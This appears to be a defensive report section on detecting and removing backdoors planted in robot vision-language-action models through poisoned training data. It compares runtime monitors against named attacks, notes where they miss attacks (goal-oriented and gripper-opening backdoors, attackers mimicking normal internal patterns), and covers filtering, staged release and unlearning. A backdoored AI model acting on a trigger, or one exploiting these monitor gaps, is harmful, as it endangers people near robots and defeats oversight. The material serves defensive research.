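If poisoned data gets through training, a monitor inside the robot may detect when a trigger activates the backdoor. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measure the model's uncertainty about each small patch of the camera image as the image passes through the network. In the backdoored models they studied, a trigger made this uncertainty unusually uniform. Their monitor learns the normal pattern from a few clean runs and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. It then temporarily masks small regions of the image. If masking one restores the normal pattern, the monitor fills in that region from its surroundings and the robot continues. Otherwise, the system falls back to a safe state.

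In simulation, the monitor detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with BadVLA's trigger and all 2,000 with INFUSE, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs for each attack. With BadVLA's trigger present, the defence raised the robot's success rate from zero to between 84 and 98 percent, depending on the group of tasks. Compressing the images or adding noise instead had no effect. On a real arm, the trigger reduced success to 1 in 30 attempts on each of two tasks. The defence raised this to 15 and 24 in 30, close to the 17 and 28 that the same backdoored model achieved without the trigger.

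These results did not carry over to other attacks. *TMT* introduces a rival detector and tests both on seven simulated tasks that neither had seen during setup:

| Attack | TrustVLA: caught | TrustVLA: false alarms | TMT: caught | TMT: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA (robot fails) | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Goal-oriented (robot does attacker's task) | 18% | 51% | 83% | 9% |
| DropVLA (robot opens its gripper) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 74% | 0% |

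The goal-oriented attack is the most relevant to staged scenes because it uses a physical object. TrustVLA flagged normal runs more often than attacked ones. A robot that smoothly carries out the attacker's task behaves much like one doing its intended task, and an unfamiliar task can look as unusual to a detector as an attack.

TMT trains two small networks on normal runs. One learns what the model's internal representation of its input usually looks like, and the other predicts how that representation changes from one layer of the model to the next. A large error in either raises an alarm. The second network monitors one pair of layers, which the system chooses after confirming a backdoor incident on a familiar task. Detecting DropVLA depended almost entirely on this second network, as the first alone caught only 15 percent. The monitor may therefore be most likely to miss a robot's first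 encounter with a new backdoor.

On a real arm, TMT detected every attacked run of two unfamiliar tasks with no false alarms. But the test included only about 60 normal runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5 percent. A much simpler detector that uses only the robot's own state did equally well. At the 9 percent false-alarm rate from simulation, a robot doing 200 tasks a day would have about 17 false alarms a day.

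Both teams tested attacks that other researchers had designed without these monitors in mind. Fu and colleagues state that they do not claim to stop attackers who imitate normal internal patterns.

### Saving the rare scenes

Filters are more likely to flag unusual episodes, which are often the ones a robot most needs. If 500 of the 99,900 good episodes show rare events, such as recovering a dropped cup, and a filter wrongly flags 40 percent of those rare episodes, the developer loses 200 of them. The overall false-alarm rate can still be 5 percent because rare episodes are such a small share of the good ones.

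Agia and colleagues found this problem with a real robot that had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up first. When the team changed the bin's weight distribution, sliding became unreliable, and a robot trained on all the data failed every time. A filter that favoured consistent demonstrations rated the pick-up ones as poor quality because they varied more, so a robot trained on the filtered data kept sliding the bin. CUPID kept more of the pick-up demonstrations and raised success to between 84 and 88 percent, but only because the team had tested the robot with the altered bin.

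Verified examples can be biased too. When Xu and colleagues gave RoboDrop reference demonstrations that all approached an object from the right, it kept only 10 of 17 good demonstrations from the left. With a more balanced reference set, it kept 12 of 15. The final robots performed about equally well on that task. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) argues that for robots facing tasks they have never practised, diversity is scarcer than quality, and that filtering sacrifices diversity to protect quality.

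Developers can filter or weight individual frames instead of keeping or deleting a whole episode. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cuts out unstable frames and keeps the usable stretches around them. *IronMind* (2026) samples higher-quality frames more often during training. These methods keep more of the data from episodes with accidental faults, but they might also keep the harmful part of a poisoned episode.

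Quarantine keeps flagged episodes out of training without deleting them. Reviewers can start with the rarest scenes and release an episode when they understand why the filter flagged it, or when an independent contributor has recorded something similar. They should also check some unflagged data, though random checks usually miss poisoned episodes when these are rare. If ten poisoned episodes remain among about 95,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none.

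Staged release also tests the robot itself. The developer trains a trial model with the new batch, compares it with the current one, and runs it on a few supervised robots before updating the rest. If a fault appears in one task in 1,000, 100 supervised tasks have about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and 3,000 tasks have a 95 percent chance. A backdoor whose trigger never appears during the trial would still go undetected.

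### Combining checks, and removing what they missed

Two checks can work together in opposite ways. Suppose each catches 90 percent of poisoned episodes and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among the 100,000 episodes:

| Rule | Poisoned episodes flagged | Good episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 4,995 |
| Either check | 99 | 9,740 |
| Both checks | 81 | 250 |

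A sensible system might quarantine an episode if either check flags it and send it for urgent review if both do. Fast checks for broken files and impossible motion can run first, leaving fewer episodes for slow methods such as influence scoring. Caps and robust training then limit the effect of any remaining poisoned data, and a monitor checks the trained robot's behavior. The table shows a best case, because a convincingly staged episode may pass every check for technical faults.

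Once a developer finds a bad contributor, they first isolate all other data from that contributor. The platform in *AIRoA MoMa* makes this easier by storing each uploaded batch as a separate, version-tagged dataset, so the developer can rebuild the training data without a suspect batch. If the developer knows only that the robot misbehaved, *Delta-Influence* (2024) offers a way to trace the behaviour to the responsible training examples, using as little as one instance of it. The developer then retrains without those examples.

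Retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit the trained model instead, which they call unlearning. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup, 30 of which taught it to release the cup in the wrong place and knock it over. The arm succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts after retraining without those 30, and in 18 of 20 with an edited model.

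Closer inspection showed that the edit was incomplete. At the moments where the good and bad demonstrations diverged, the edited model's actions had moved only about a quarter of the way toward those of a retrained model. A test for whether a model had trained on particular demonstrations still identified the 30 perfectly. Li and colleagues were mainly concerned with people who withdraw consent and did not study backdoors, but their result suggests that a poisoned robot could pass its normal tests after an edit and still retain some of what it learned from the poisoned data. *VLA-Forget* (2026) offers one reason, which is that a VLA model can store a harmful association in the part that interprets images, the part that produces movements or the connection between them, so an edit to one part may leave the rest in place.

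Knowing the trigger helps developers repair a backdoored model. In a preliminary simulated test, *TMT* trained backdoored models to act the same way with the trigger as without it. Their success rate with the trigger rose from almost zero to at least 92 percent, and their success rate without it changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. This training requires matching images with and without the trigger, so a developer would have to identify the trigger first.

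Every form of repair is limited if the developer hasn't found all the manipulated data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods deteriorate rapidly when the developer has identified less than 80 percent of it. Retraining has a similar problem, because the new model learns from any manipulated data still in the dataset. Retraining must also begin from a point before the model learned from the manipulated recordings. If they were used in pre-training, fine-tuning the pre-trained model again on clean data is not equivalent to training without them. The developer must also remove any synthetic episodes generated by a world model that learned from those recordings.
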